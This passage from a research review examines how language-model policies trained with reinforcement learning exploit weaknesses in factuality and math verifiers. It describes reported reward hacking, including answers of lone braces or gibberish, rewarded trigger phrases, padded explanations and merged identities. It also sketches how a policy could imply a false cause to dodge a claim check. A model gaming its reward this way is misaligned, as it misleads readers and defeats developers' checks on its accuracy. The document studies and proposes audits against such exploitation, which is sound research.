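The source of evidence affects both problems. VeriScore's web searches can find support for claims about Kiri, garden designers or immigration law. FActScore checks claims against a single Wikipedia article, which would confirm few such claims, whether or not the change of subject is explicit. A reward based on that article would therefore encourage changes of subject less, but it would also lead to more wrong rejections.

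## Which wordings and claim structures lead a verifier to accept false claims?

The largest collection of verifier mistakes under training pressure comes from rubric grading. From their four main runs, Mahmoud and colleagues gathered 53,447 cases where the training verifier credited a criterion that all three models on the reference panel rejected. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the criterion, the verifier's explanation and the panel's explanations, then wrote one sentence on why the verifier was wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues grouped these sentences into three types, and a smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, assigned the cases to those types.

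One medical criterion requires an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red-cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The answers in this list are invented examples of how each type of mistake could arise with that criterion.

- Part of a compound criterion met (36.0% of cases). An answer compares plasma with red cells but never mentions dilution, and the verifier gives full credit for half the content. Most of these cases lacked one of two required elements. A few were lists with too few items.
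- Implied content treated as stated (34.6%). An answer mentions that mild anaemia is common in pregnancy, and the verifier supplies the missing explanation itself. In about half of these cases, the answer lacked the required statement altogether. In most of the others, it lacked a required reason, contrast or qualification.
- A match at the wrong level of detail (29.4%). An answer mentions that blood volume rises in pregnancy. This is the right topic but not the required statement.

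The first type was common even though the grading instructions told the verifier to give credit only if an answer met every part of a criterion.

### The same mistakes on factual claims

No study in this literature has sorted the claims that a verifier wrongly accepts into the three types, so applying them to factual claims is an inference. A rubric grader checks whether an answer meets a criterion, while a claim verifier checks whether the retrieved evidence supports a claim, so the equivalent mistake is to accept a claim that goes beyond the evidence.

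Suppose a web search shows that Mara Ellison, an invented marine biologist, directed a research station until a colleague succeeded her in 2016, and that she studied a rare species of kelp. A verifier might then accept these false claims:

| Type of mistake | False claim | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound claim | Ellison was the first woman to direct the station | She directed it |
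| Implied content | Ellison retired in 2016 | She left that post in 2016 |
| Wrong level of detail | Ellison discovered a rare species of kelp | She studied the species |

Claim extraction partly protects against the first type. FActScore's extractor would probably split "Ellison founded and directed the station" into two claims, and evidence for one would not count as support for the other. "The first woman to direct the station" is harder to split because the false part is the word "first".

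Going beyond the evidence raises a policy's reward only if it adds another accepted claim or replaces one that the verifier would reject. The policy usually writes without seeing the evidence, so it would have to learn a general habit, such as calling people the first to do something, that produces accepted claims often enough to raise its reward overall.

### Did training find new kinds of mistakes?

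The mix of types of mistake hardly changed during training. It was also similar in medicine and science and under both verifiers, although the weak verifier gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that training produces more of the same mistakes, and that these come from general limits of rubric verification rather than one model's weaknesses. If claim verifiers behaved the same way, developers could learn which mistakes to expect by studying the base model's text.

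However, the method could easily have missed a new weakness in the verifier. Mahmoud and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the explanations rather than the answer, and told it to leave out all subject matter and describe only the logical structure of each mistake. If the policy had found a phrase that made the verifier more likely to accept false claims, or a topic on which the verifier made more errors, the resulting mistakes could still have fallen into the same three types in the same proportions. The types are also broad, and the paper describes no human check of how the models sorted the mistakes.

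In the medical run with the strong verifier, the share of safety-disclaimer criteria the policy met, such as advice to see a doctor, rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. The share for criteria that require a specific factual statement rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%. These figures come from the panel and don't measure verifier errors, but they show that a policy can move heavily towards one kind of content without any visible change in the mix of mistakes.

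Policies in other domains have found exploits that developers had to fix. For example, an agent trained with the automatic grader from *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, learned to write text so complex that it overwhelmed the judge model.

Two further studies suggest that the number of errors a verifier makes is a poor guide to which ones a policy will exploit. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), which uses programs as verifiers, found that reward hacking increased when the same error could be exploited on more prompts. The effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model, so it seems to depend on the model applying behavior it learned on one prompt to others. Two corrections that removed the same number of verifier errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart.

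*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter policy against verifiers that each had a fault in one stage, while an exact check scored every output. In every repeated run, training against one lenient verifier produced less true reward than training on the exact check. A second lenient verifier, with a different design, caused a larger loss.

A blind spot is therefore most worrying if a policy can reach it with a small change to its usual answers and then use it on many questions. Studies of factual text have found several blind spots in verifiers without training a model against those verifiers. For each blind spot, it matters how easily a policy could reach it and whether any factuality-trained model has done so.

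### True facts about different people

Llama-13b-chat, an open model from Meta, wrote a biography of Dick Hanley that combined two people of that name. It gave the birth year of a swimmer, 1936, and the death year of an American football coach, 1970. Wikipedia supports every claim in the biography even though no such person existed.

Chiang and Lee (*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, 2024) tested how often this happens. They collected 500 names from Wikipedia, each shared by 4.6 people on average. For each name, they gave language models five retrieved passages and asked for a biography. Three annotators labelled 300 biographies, 100 from each of three models, under two rules. The looser rule, based on FActScore, accepted a claim if any page about someone with that name supported it. The stricter rule, D-FActScore, grouped the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, then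 checked each group against the page of the person who fitted it best.

| Model | Claims supported, looser rule | Claims supported, stricter rule | Share of accepted claims that are false of the person described |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 6% |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% | 9% |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 17% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. People applied both rules, so a verifier that followed the looser rule perfectly would still accept claims that fail the stricter one. For Llama, it would accept about three quarters of them.

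As with changes of subject, a verifier that searches the web for each claim is more likely to be misled than one that checks a single fixed page, because separate searches can find support on pages about different people.

A policy could easily come to exploit this blind spot, since these models combined facts about different people without any factuality training. Each of Llama's biographies read as the life of one person but drew on 1.7 people on average. Llama also copied more sentences from the retrieved passages than Tulu, which put it 2.9 points ahead under the looser rule and 4.8 behind under the stricter one. A reward based on the looser rule would favour this copying. But Chiang and Lee chose ambiguous names and gave the models passages about several people who shared each name. A policy that writes from memory about people with unusual names would have fewer chances to mix them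 up.

There is no confirmed case of merged identities in a factuality-trained model. The FactGRPO answer that switched from Rangi to Kiri Te Kanawa came close, but it named both women. The audit by Amatya and colleagues did not accept evidence about a namesake, and it found so few wrong acceptances of any kind that merged identities must have been rare in its small sample.

### True statements that add up to a false account

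A false account can also consist entirely of true statements about the right people. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark of such accounts built from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. In one example, Mike's violence came before both a breakup and Amy's outing with John. The misleading version puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

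To make each misleading version, GPT-4o-mini split a correct summary into events, a program shuffled them, and GPT-4o-mini wrote them up as a story in the new order. The four difficulty levels differ in the share of event pairs reversed, from 80–90% at the easiest to 5–15% at the hardest. Two annotators checked 50 summaries with their four misleading versions. Depending on the level, they found that 96–100% of the versions changed the meaning and 98–100% kept the events intact.

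The benchmark measures how often a verifier gives a correct summary a higher score than a misleading one (AUC-ROC), where 50% is chance.

| Method | Average | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore, using GPT-4o-mini | 50.5% | 49.7% |
| AlignScore, a trained model that checks each sentence | 56.6% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, judging the whole summary | 64.2% | 58.6% |
| DoveScore, using GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 57.9% |

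The same model performed at chance when it checked separate claims and somewhat better when it judged the whole text. This is strong evidence that splitting the text removes the information needed to detect the error.

DoveScore is the remedy that Zheng and colleagues propose. It separates claims about events from descriptive claims and calculates

DoveScore = α·S_E·S_EO + (1 − α)·S_D

where S_E and S_D are the supported shares of event and descriptive claims, α is the share of all claims that describe events, and S_EO is 1 minus the share of supported event pairs in the wrong order. If a text has eight event claims and two descriptive ones, all supported, but half the event pairs are reversed, it scores 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6. Ordinary precision would be 1. In practice, DoveScore was only about one point better than GPT-4o-mini judging the whole text, and slightly worse at the hardest level.

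Claim extraction can also lose conditions and causes in ordinary answers. In *VERIFACT*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran SAFE's extractor on answers by GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B to 14 real user prompts. Four annotators found that 12.7% of the 451 extracted claims were incomplete, and about half of those had lost a condition. For example, an answer predicted that the price of gold could fall by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, but the extracted claim left out the condition about demand. The extractor also missed an average of 1.24 relations of time or cause per answer.

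If a claim leaves out the part that makes the original statement false, the verifier may accept a true claim that the answer never made. Conversely, a prediction that loses its condition may become too strong, and the verifier may reject it. Liu and colleagues counted lost context rather than wrong verdicts, so their figures don't show which error is more common.

The precision and detail terms in the reward used by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues don't change when sentences are reordered, so they neither penalise nor encourage a misleading order of events. The relevance term might penalise one, but it has little weight.

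A policy can raise the precision term by implying a false cause instead of stating it. Suppose it writes that a harbour closed because the mayor had taken bribes, when both events happened but the bribes didn't cause the closure. If the verifier extracts the causal claim and rejects it, the policy can delete "because" and state the two events side by side. The precision term rises because the verifier has one claim fewer to reject, but readers may still infer that the bribes caused the closure.

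This change is small and would work on many topics, so a policy could plausibly learn it, but no published check shows whether one has. The FactTune raters counted incorrect facts, and Amatya and colleagues labelled one claim at a time, so neither check would reliably catch a false relation that the answer only implied.

### Phrases that raise a score

Some wordings raise a factuality score without adding any facts. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) tested six metrics that score a summary against its source. Five rely on models trained for particular tasks, such as answering questions or judging whether one text follows from another. The sixth is a prompt to GPT-4o-mini.

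Ramprasad and Wallace took summaries that contained an error and compared human corrections of the error with GPT-4 rewordings meant to leave the facts unchanged. Some metrics' scores changed more after the rewording than after the correction. For most metrics, adding random sentences from the source to the faulty summary also raised the score disproportionately, often by at least as much as correcting the error did.

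They then looked for word pairs that were common in high-scoring summaries and chose the phrase "the document discusses". They also wrote a sentence asserting that the summary followed from the document. Appending such phrases to summaries raised the scores of four metrics by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as a factual correction. The phrases on their own scored more than 0.2 higher than the original summaries. In one hand-picked example, MiniCheck, a small fact-checking model, gave 0.005 to a claim that water has "structural memory" and 0.49 to the same claim followed by "The document discusses."

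GPT-4o-mini was largely unaffected, which is reassuring for verifiers that prompt a language model, such as SAFE. Claim extraction should also remove a phrase that states no fact, but VeriScore accepted bare song titles, so extractors don't always do this. The risk is greater if a small trained model scores the whole answer.

A policy that writes biographies would rarely produce "the document discusses" by chance, so training would have few opportunities to reward it. The policy could produce more ordinary phrases often enough for training to reward them. Planted-bias experiments by Wang and colleagues show that policies can learn to add rewarded words and blessings, but people who checked factuality-trained models have reported nothing similar.

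GPT-4o-mini had a different weakness. It sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source. When Ramprasad and Wallace gave it Wikipedia articles altered to support a false claim and contradict the true one, it still scored the true claim higher in 3.1% of cases. With unaltered articles, it scored the unsupported claim higher in only 0.2%.

For a claim verifier, the harmful case is the reverse, when the model has learned something false and accepts it despite correct evidence. The experiment did not test this, but FActScore's mistake about Samuel Oboh's nationality looks like an example. A policy that has learned the same misconceptions as the verifier might get false claims accepted without changing its wording. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained one Llama model with a verifier built on another, so the two likely share some misconceptions.

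### Evidence for each blind spot

| Blind spot | Evidence that verifiers fail on it | Evidence that training leads to it |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that go beyond the evidence | 53,447 wrong credits in rubric grading; the extension to factual claims is an inference | Wrong credits grew under a weak rubric verifier; no measurement on factual claims |
| Facts about people with the same name | 6% to 17% of accepted claims were false of the person described (Chiang and Lee) | No confirmed case; few wrong acceptances of any kind in the audit by Amatya and colleagues |
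| True events in a misleading order | FActScore performed at chance (Zheng and colleagues) | None; precision rewards are indifferent to order |
| Lost conditions and causes | 12.7% of SAFE's extracted claims were incomplete (Liu and colleagues); wrong verdicts not counted | None; deleting a rejected causal claim would raise the reward |
| Phrases that state no fact | Scores rose by 0.1 to 0.15 on four of six metrics, but hardly at all with GPT-4o-mini (Ramprasad and Wallace) | None in factuality training; policies learned planted phrases in rubric training |
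| False claims that the verifier's model believes | One published example from FActScore; GPT-4o-mini sometimes preferred its own knowledge to the source | None |

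## Does accuracy on base-model text predict accuracy late in training?

Min and colleagues found with FActScore that a verifier's accuracy can depend on which model wrote the text, even when no model was trained against the verifier. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested math verifiers that compare a model's final answer with a known correct one. They collected 8,000 answers from four models and used GPT-4o's judgments as the reference, after checking that these agreed closely with human labels (κ = 0.93 on 1,000 answers).

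One common verifier uses hand-written rules to decide whether two expressions are equal. It almost never accepted a wrong answer, but it recognised only 92% of the correct answers from the two models that write long chains of reasoning, and a clearly higher share from the two weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this gap to harder problems, which only the stronger models solve and whose answers the rules often fail to match. The verifier could therefore reject a larger share of a model's correct answers as the model improves during training.

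Initial accuracy is some guide to what happens later in training. In the rubric experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, the policy increasingly exploited the verifier that had been less accurate before training. But other experiments show that a verifier can score better before training and do worse during it.

### A mathematics verifier that failed after 450 iterations

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on DeepscaleR, a set of mathematics problems. A rule-based verifier judged each answer first, and a small language model rechecked the answers that the rules rejected. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o judged the policy's answers to 1,000 sampled training problems, and the researchers used its average verdict as the true reward.

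The verifier that failed was R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, which the researchers had made by fine-tuning DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to judge answers. After about 450 iterations, its reward surged while GPT-4o's later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with a long stretch of gibberish. The original model, without the fine-tuning, did the same job with no such divergence. (One sentence in the paper also lists the fine-tuned verifier among the stable ones, apparently by mistake for the original.)

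The table compares these two verifiers with xVerify-3B-Ia, which gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts. Both are calculated only on DeepscaleR answers that the rules had not accepted.

| Second-opinion verifier | Precision | Recall | Fooled by empty symbols | Fooled by gibberish | Result in training |
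|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1.5B model | 70% | 50% | 23.6% | 20.8% | Stayed close to GPT-4o |
| Fine-tuned 1.5B model | 69% | 58% | 29.5% | 10.6% | Exploited after about 450 iterations |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | 84% | 65% | 0.2% | 0.0% | Stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o |

Averaged over four problem sets, fine-tuning raised precision from 68% to 73% and recall from 49% to 62%. On the problems used for training, though, all of the gain was in recall. For every 100 correct answers in that test, the original model accepted about 21 wrong ones and the fine-tuned model about 26, calculated from the precision and recall in the table. Ranking the three verifiers by wrong acceptances therefore puts them in the right order, but hardly anyone would have predicted a collapse from the difference between 21 and 26.

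The test answers also came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a capable model that was unlikely to answer a problem with a brace. Testing on the policy's own early text probably wouldn't have helped either, because the training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's until about iteration 450.

The two columns on fooling the verifiers come from a separate test, in which Huang and colleagues replaced the answers to 471 problems with 13 kinds of nonsense or manipulation. The test correctly identified xVerify as safe. It did not correctly separate the fine-tuned model from the original, which accepted gibberish twice as often but still held up in training. Huang and colleagues suggest that the policy they trained was not strong enough to find the original model's weaknesses. With so few runs, the result could also be due to chance.

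A lone brace, like a plain refusal, contains no claims, so it would score zero under a precision reward but might score well under a reward for not contradicting any document.

### Does the verifier prefer the better answer?

GRPO compares answers to the same question, so a verifier can misjudge many claims and still reward the right answer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* tests whether a verifier's ranking of answers predicts the result of training better than the size of its errors does. The paper's task is far from checking factual claims. A fixed list of access rules determines whether a software agent's request is allowed or blocked, based on ten features such as the user's role. The model explains the decision by citing the features responsible.

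This task allows an exact reward because there are only 124,416 combinations of features. A program can list every minimal sufficient reason, meaning a set of features that fixes the decision and from which none can be removed. The explanation is then scored on

P = cited features that belong to some minimal reason / all cited features

R = the largest share of any one minimal reason that the explanation cites

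and the true reward is 2PR/(P + R), minus penalties for excessive length or the wrong decision.

Suppose three features form the only minimal reason, and the model cites those three and five others. P is 3/8, R is 1, and the true reward is 0.55. A "sufficiency" verifier, which checks only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision, gives this answer full marks.

The study built seven kinds of faulty verifier and audited them before looking at any model's output. The audit used explanations of known quality, including faithful, incomplete and padded ones, written for 60 decisions. It measured each verifier's selection error, which is the probability that the verifier scores the worse of two explanations higher, counting a tie as half an error. It also recorded whether the verifier scored explanations too high on average (optimistic) or too low (pessimistic).

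The policy then trained against each verifier for 150 steps. Its true reward on new rule sets started at 0.731, and training on the exact reward raised it to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another.

| Verifier | Selection error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency, ignores surplus features | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only, also ignores surplus features | 0.132 | 0.692 |
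| Misreads 30% of features at random | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Cannot tell similar features apart | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Lacks one access rule | 0.02–0.04 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Uses a language model to read the explanation | 0.090 | 0.865 |

(The last selection error comes from a second audit, which used decisions from the training rule sets.)

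The policy improved with every verifier whose selection error was below 0.1 and ended below its starting score with every verifier above 0.13, although the drop with the verifier that checked only the decision was within the margin of error. At the end of the first run, the sufficiency verifier's score was 0.940, while true reward had fallen to 0.667. The verifier that lacked a rule scored the trained policy more than 0.3 too low, but training with it still worked well because it usually ranked explanations correctly.

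The verifier with the highest selection error did less damage than several others. It gave almost every explanation full marks, so in 137 of the 150 steps the answers in a group had equal rewards and the policy learned nothing. The study combines these effects in a fitted formula,

damage ≈ β·s·u

where damage is the true reward lost compared with training on the exact reward, s is the selection error on the training rule sets, and u is the share of steps in which the rewards within a group differed. The constant β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. The second audit, which supplied s, took place after the original runs had finished, so for those runs the formula is a description rather than a forecast.

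The ratio of 2.3 between the two constants reflects a difference in harm per step, not in total harm. The recall-only verifier (optimistic) and the one that misread 15% of features (pessimistic) had similar selection errors in the first audit and harmed the policy by similar amounts, roughly 0.18 and 0.21. The optimistic verifier did this harm in half as many useful steps, so it did more per step.

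Whether a judge scores too high or too low can also depend on the text. In the audit, the language-model judge scored explanations slightly too low, but it gave the untrained policy's own explanations 0.884 when the true reward was 0.731. The run ended level with the exact-reward runs, so in this case the audit was a better predictor than the starting scores, which suggested that the policy would exploit the judge.

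### What held up when the experiment was repeated

The researchers repeated the work with different software, two base models and several training settings. The sufficiency verifier caused a loss compared with the exact reward in all ten repeat runs, and in seven the loss exceeded two standard errors. The policy cited more features in every one of them. The verifiers that lacked a rule or confused similar features again did almost no harm, and optimistic verifiers again had the larger constant.

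The sufficiency verifier did less damage in the repeats, causing a loss of 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original setting. The estimated ratio between the optimistic and pessimistic constants was 3.2, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 10.5. Changes to numerical precision, the number of trained weights and the amount of training did not explain the smaller losses.

One prediction about the policy itself was correct. With the base model Phi-3.5-mini, a longer supervised stage raised the starting score from 0.672 to 0.764, and the damage grew from 0.017 to 0.087. Both runs used the same verifier, so the difference came from what the policy could already do, and an audit of the verifier alone cannot predict it.

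The sufficiency verifier's verdicts were correct for the property it checked, so it is more like a claim verifier that rewards filler than one that accepts false claims. The results support testing how a claim verifier ranks answers, but they give no reason to expect that a selection error of 0.1 would be safe for factual text.

### Are noisy verifiers good enough?

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models to write short Python programs and scored them by running tests. In their main experiment, they sometimes reversed every test result for a whole group of answers to one problem. Reversing the rewards turns each advantage A into −A, so if this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

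(1 − p)·A + p·(−A) = (1 − 2p)·A

With 20% random noise in the rewards (p = 0.2), the policy gets 60% of the normal training signal, which still points the right way on average. Late in training, Qwen3-8B scored 0.890 with correct rewards, 0.884 at 20% noise, 0.870 at 30% and 0.806 at 40%. The 95% interval for the change between correct rewards and 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* cites Plesner and colleagues for the view that random noise is harmless up to 15%, but they explicitly state that they do not claim a general threshold.

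Reversing whole groups also does less harm than flipping each test result separately, which is closer to how a claim verifier with independent random mistakes behaves. At a 10% noise rate, separate flips lowered Qwen3-8B's best score from 0.900 to 0.854, while reversing whole groups lowered it to 0.891, though only two runs support the 0.854 figure. Noise rates from different studies are hard to compare because their effect depends on how the errors are applied. In the access-rule task, for example, misreading 5% of features affects about 40% of explanations, because each explanation involves ten features.

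Egashira and colleagues report similar results for random errors, although they appear to reach the opposite conclusion. Their models started with an accuracy near 20% in decimal arithmetic, and the table gives their final accuracy.

| Wrong answers that the verifier accepts | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| A random 20% | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| A random 50% | 82.2% | 87.4% |
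| Those within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Those containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Those containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered scores by 3 to 6 points. Accepting only those wrong answers that were near misses lowered them by 16 points for one model and 39 for the other. As in the invented example of selection, repeatable errors did more damage than random ones. When a repeatable error was made less reliable, so that the word "python" triggered a wrong acceptance only half the time, the models stopped exploiting it and learned almost normally.

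So the two papers disagree less about noise than their titles suggest. The important property of a real verifier is how much of its error is repeatable, and Plesner and colleagues also provide limited evidence on this. They replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30B judge, the policy's true score peaked at 0.871 and ended at 0.869. With a 4B judge, it peaked early at 0.704 and fell to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. They did only one run with each judge, and the judges differed in the number of their errors as well as the kind.

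Claim verifiers probably make both random and recurring errors. A search engine that returns different pages from day to day can cause random errors, while a shared misconception or confusing people who have the same name would cause recurring ones.

### Low initial error, bad result

In another arithmetic experiment, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted near misses by having the verifier accept them on only one side of the right answer. The verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the trained models did worse, especially OLMo3-7B. The researchers suggest that the one-sided error pushed the policy towards systematically high or low estimates.

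The same verifier fault can also ruin one model and not affect another. Rewarding the word "python" destroyed the accuracy of both base models in the table, but Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote the word during training, so it learned as if the verifier were perfect.

False rejections can make a verifier look less useful for training than it is. One verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first was nearly all of them. Qwen3-1.7B, trained with this verifier, learned to answer in Chinese and then improved, though later than usual. This is mildly reassuring about the many true claims that VeriScore rejects, provided the policy can restate them in a form that VeriScore accepts, which it can't do when evidence about the topic is missing altogether.

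For each of their trigger phrases t, about 60 in all, Egashira and colleagues also calculated the conditional advantage

C(t) = average true advantage of the answers that contain t

A positive value means that answers containing the phrase are better than the model's other answers to the same problem. Four of the phrases show why an initial error rate isn't enough.

| Rewarded phrase | Share of base-model answers | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
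|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |

The first two phrases were about equally common, but one led to collapse and the other to a mediocre but working model. The first and third had nearly the same conditional advantage, but the third was rarer and did no visible harm. To predict the harm, a developer would need to know both a phrase's frequency and its conditional advantage. Both can be measured on labelled base-model answers, but only for a blind spot somebody has already identified.

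### A factuality probe re-tested after training

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) re-tested their factuality checker on the trained model. The checker uses probes, which are small classifiers that use the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the probes' training examples with the help of web search. Like Li and colleagues' truthfulness reward model, the trained probes don't look anything up.

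One pair of probes finds claims and estimates whether each is false. The policy, Gemma-3-12B-IT, then decides whether to keep, retract or correct each flagged claim. A second pair scores the policy's retractions and corrections, and these scores are the main part of the reward. During training, the reward probes read the internal state of a frozen base model as it processes the policy's text, so the policy can influence them only through what it writes.

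Before the policy's training, the probe that flags false claims had an AUC of 0.94 on held-out examples, meaning it ranked a false claim above a supported one 94% of the time. On the trained policy's text, 85% to 88% of the flagged claims were false, but the system caught only 56% to 61% of all false claims. Its false-support rate, the share of false claims it missed, was therefore about 40%.

This doesn't show that the probe got worse. An AUC summarises performance across all thresholds, while the later figures apply to only one, and some of the misses occurred because the system failed to locate the claim. Training also didn't reward the policy for getting false claims past this probe, so the results provide little evidence about whether a policy would learn to exploit it.

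The reward probes are more relevant because the policy trained directly against them. Prasad and colleagues used them to choose the best of 32 attempts to fix each flagged claim. The share of successful fixes, as graded by Gemini, was essentially the same whether the probes read the trained model's internal state or the base model's. This comparison, from one run, tests whether the probes still work inside the changed model, but it doesn't compare their error rates on text written before and after training.

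The success rate is better evidence, and it rose over the 360 training steps when graded by Gemini. The policy also made about 10% fewer false claims when it answered without intervention, while the number of claims per answer hardly changed (63.4, against 63.6 for the base model). Large-scale exploitation would probably have prevented these gains. Even so, 42% of the flagged false claims remained unresolved after the probes had picked the best attempt, so a high score did not guarantee that a claim had been resolved. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so a mistake it makes consistently could have inflated the gains, even though Prasad and colleagues audited some of the labels by hand.

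### Which tests are worth running before training?

Overall agreement with human labels is the weakest guide, because it doesn't show which answers benefit from the verifier's mistakes. Suppose answer A has 8 true claims out of 10 and answer B has 6. The first verifier rejects every false claim but also rejects three true ones in each answer. It is right on 14 of the 20 claims, or 70%, and scores A at 5/10 and B at 3/10. The second verifier makes no mistakes on A but accepts all four false claims in B. It is right on 16 of the 20, or 80%, and scores A at 8/10 and B at 10/10. A policy trained with the second verifier would learn to write more answers like B.

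A developer can measure a verifier's selection error directly by having people label pairs of base-model answers to the same question, then counting how often the verifier prefers the less accurate one. Estimating an error of about 0.10 to within 0.05 would take roughly 140 pairs. At the nine minutes per biography that Tian and colleagues cite, labelling all 280 answers would take about 42 hours. That is feasible for a serious training run, and the same labels would give a false-support rate on the base model's claims.

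However, testing a verifier on base-model answers alone is not enough. The access-rule audit exposed the sufficiency verifier's weakness because the test included padded explanations. A similar test for factual text would add answers with known faults, such as merged identities, true events in a misleading order, or filler in place of a refusal, and check whether the verifier scores them above honest answers. If it does, and the policy already writes such answers occasionally, the verifier is a poor choice for training. Even a verifier that passes may still have weaknesses that nobody thought to test. Huang and colleagues built their test of symbols and gibberish only after a policy had learned to fool a verifier with both.

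## How can drift be measured in a training run?

To measure verifier drift, developers need human labels for a verifier's verdicts on the outputs of at least two models, collected in the same way and reported separately for each model. Even the audit by Amatya and colleagues did not provide this. The protocol here combines steps from different studies, but no published factuality study has carried out all of them.

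### Collecting and labelling the claims

Developers choose a few hundred prompts that the policy doesn't see in training. The base model and several checkpoints answer all of them with the same generation settings. If each checkpoint answered different prompts, a harder set could look like drift. One checkpoint should be taken right after any supervised stage, to separate its effects from those of the later optimisation. The others should be spread across the whole run, because an early checkpoint would miss a late change, like the jump in refusals in one KnowRL run.

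The verifier should judge all the answers in one batch, including the base model's. Search results change over time, and Amatya and colleagues warn that providers may change the commercial models that act as judges. If the base model's verdicts were months older than the rest, these changes could be mistaken for drift.

Next, developers randomly sample both the claims that the verifier supported and those it rejected. They could estimate what share of supported claims are false from the supported claims alone, but the false-support rate and true precision also depend on the rejected claims. Checking only rejected claims would miss all the false supports.

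In *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) used a version of GPT-4o with web search to label claims, and people reviewed only those it labelled false or unverifiable. For their purpose, which was not to measure drift, this was a sensible use of limited time, since about 90% of the model's "true" labels were right, compared with about 40% of the others. On one model's answers, the review raised label accuracy from 78% to 91%. But the wrong "true" labels stayed in the data, and these are the errors that matter most in a drift study.

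Annotators should receive the claims from all checkpoints in random order, without the verifier's verdicts or the names of the checkpoints. Someone who knows that a claim comes from a late checkpoint may look harder for a mistake, and someone who sees that the verifier marked it "supported" may stop looking too soon. Annotators should also see only the few sentences needed to understand the claim, because they may be able to identify the checkpoint from the length or style of a whole answer.

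The annotators should also search for evidence themselves, unlike those in the audit, who had no way to correct a bad retrieval. Some claims will still be unresolved. Developers can calculate the results twice, counting these claims first as true and then as false, to see whether a rise in obscure claims could explain an apparent change.

Finally, annotators should label base-model claims again in the same round as the checkpoint claims, even if labels exist from the verifier's original validation. People become stricter or more lenient with practice and may change how they apply the rules. In the audit, the first annotator revised some labels after a check against the written rules. If the base model had old labels and the checkpoints had new ones, a change in the annotators' standards could look like a change in the verifier's accuracy.

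### Recording extraction errors separately

Annotators check whether each claim matches the sentence it came from and whether the claim is true. Suppose an answer states that a drug is safe for children over twelve, and the extractor shortens this to "the drug is safe for children". If the verifier rejects the shortened claim, it may have judged the evidence correctly, and the error is in the extraction. Annotators record lost conditions, wrong subjects, duplicates and items that aren't claims in separate categories, so that researchers can see which part of the verifier is getting worse.

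The verifier and the annotators have to work from one saved list of claims, since extraction varies from run to run.

Annotators should also read a few dozen whole answers from each checkpoint, mark the false statements, and check whether the extractor included each one in its list of claims. If the share it missed rises during training, the extractor's accuracy has drifted, even if the verdicts on the extracted claims are as accurate as before.

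### Weighting the sample

Sampling equal numbers of claims from each of the two verdicts gives precise estimates for both, but the sample doesn't reflect how common each verdict is in the full text. Amatya and colleagues note that agreement on their own balanced sample is therefore not the same as agreement on all claims.

In this invented example, a late checkpoint has written 10,000 claims.

| Verdict | All claims | Annotated | Found false | Estimated false among all |
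|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 7,400 | 400 | 60 (15%) | 1,110 |
| Unsupported | 2,600 | 400 | 240 (60%) | 1,560 |

Each annotated supported claim represents 7,400/400 = 18.5 claims, and each annotated unsupported claim represents 2,600/400 = 6.5. The false share of supported claims is 15% and needs no weighting, because it concerns only one verdict. The false-support rate is

(60 × 18.5) / (60 × 18.5 + 240 × 6.5) = 1,110/2,670 ≈ 42%

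Without the weights, it would seem to be 60/300, or 20%. True precision would also be wrong, at 62.5% instead of 73%.

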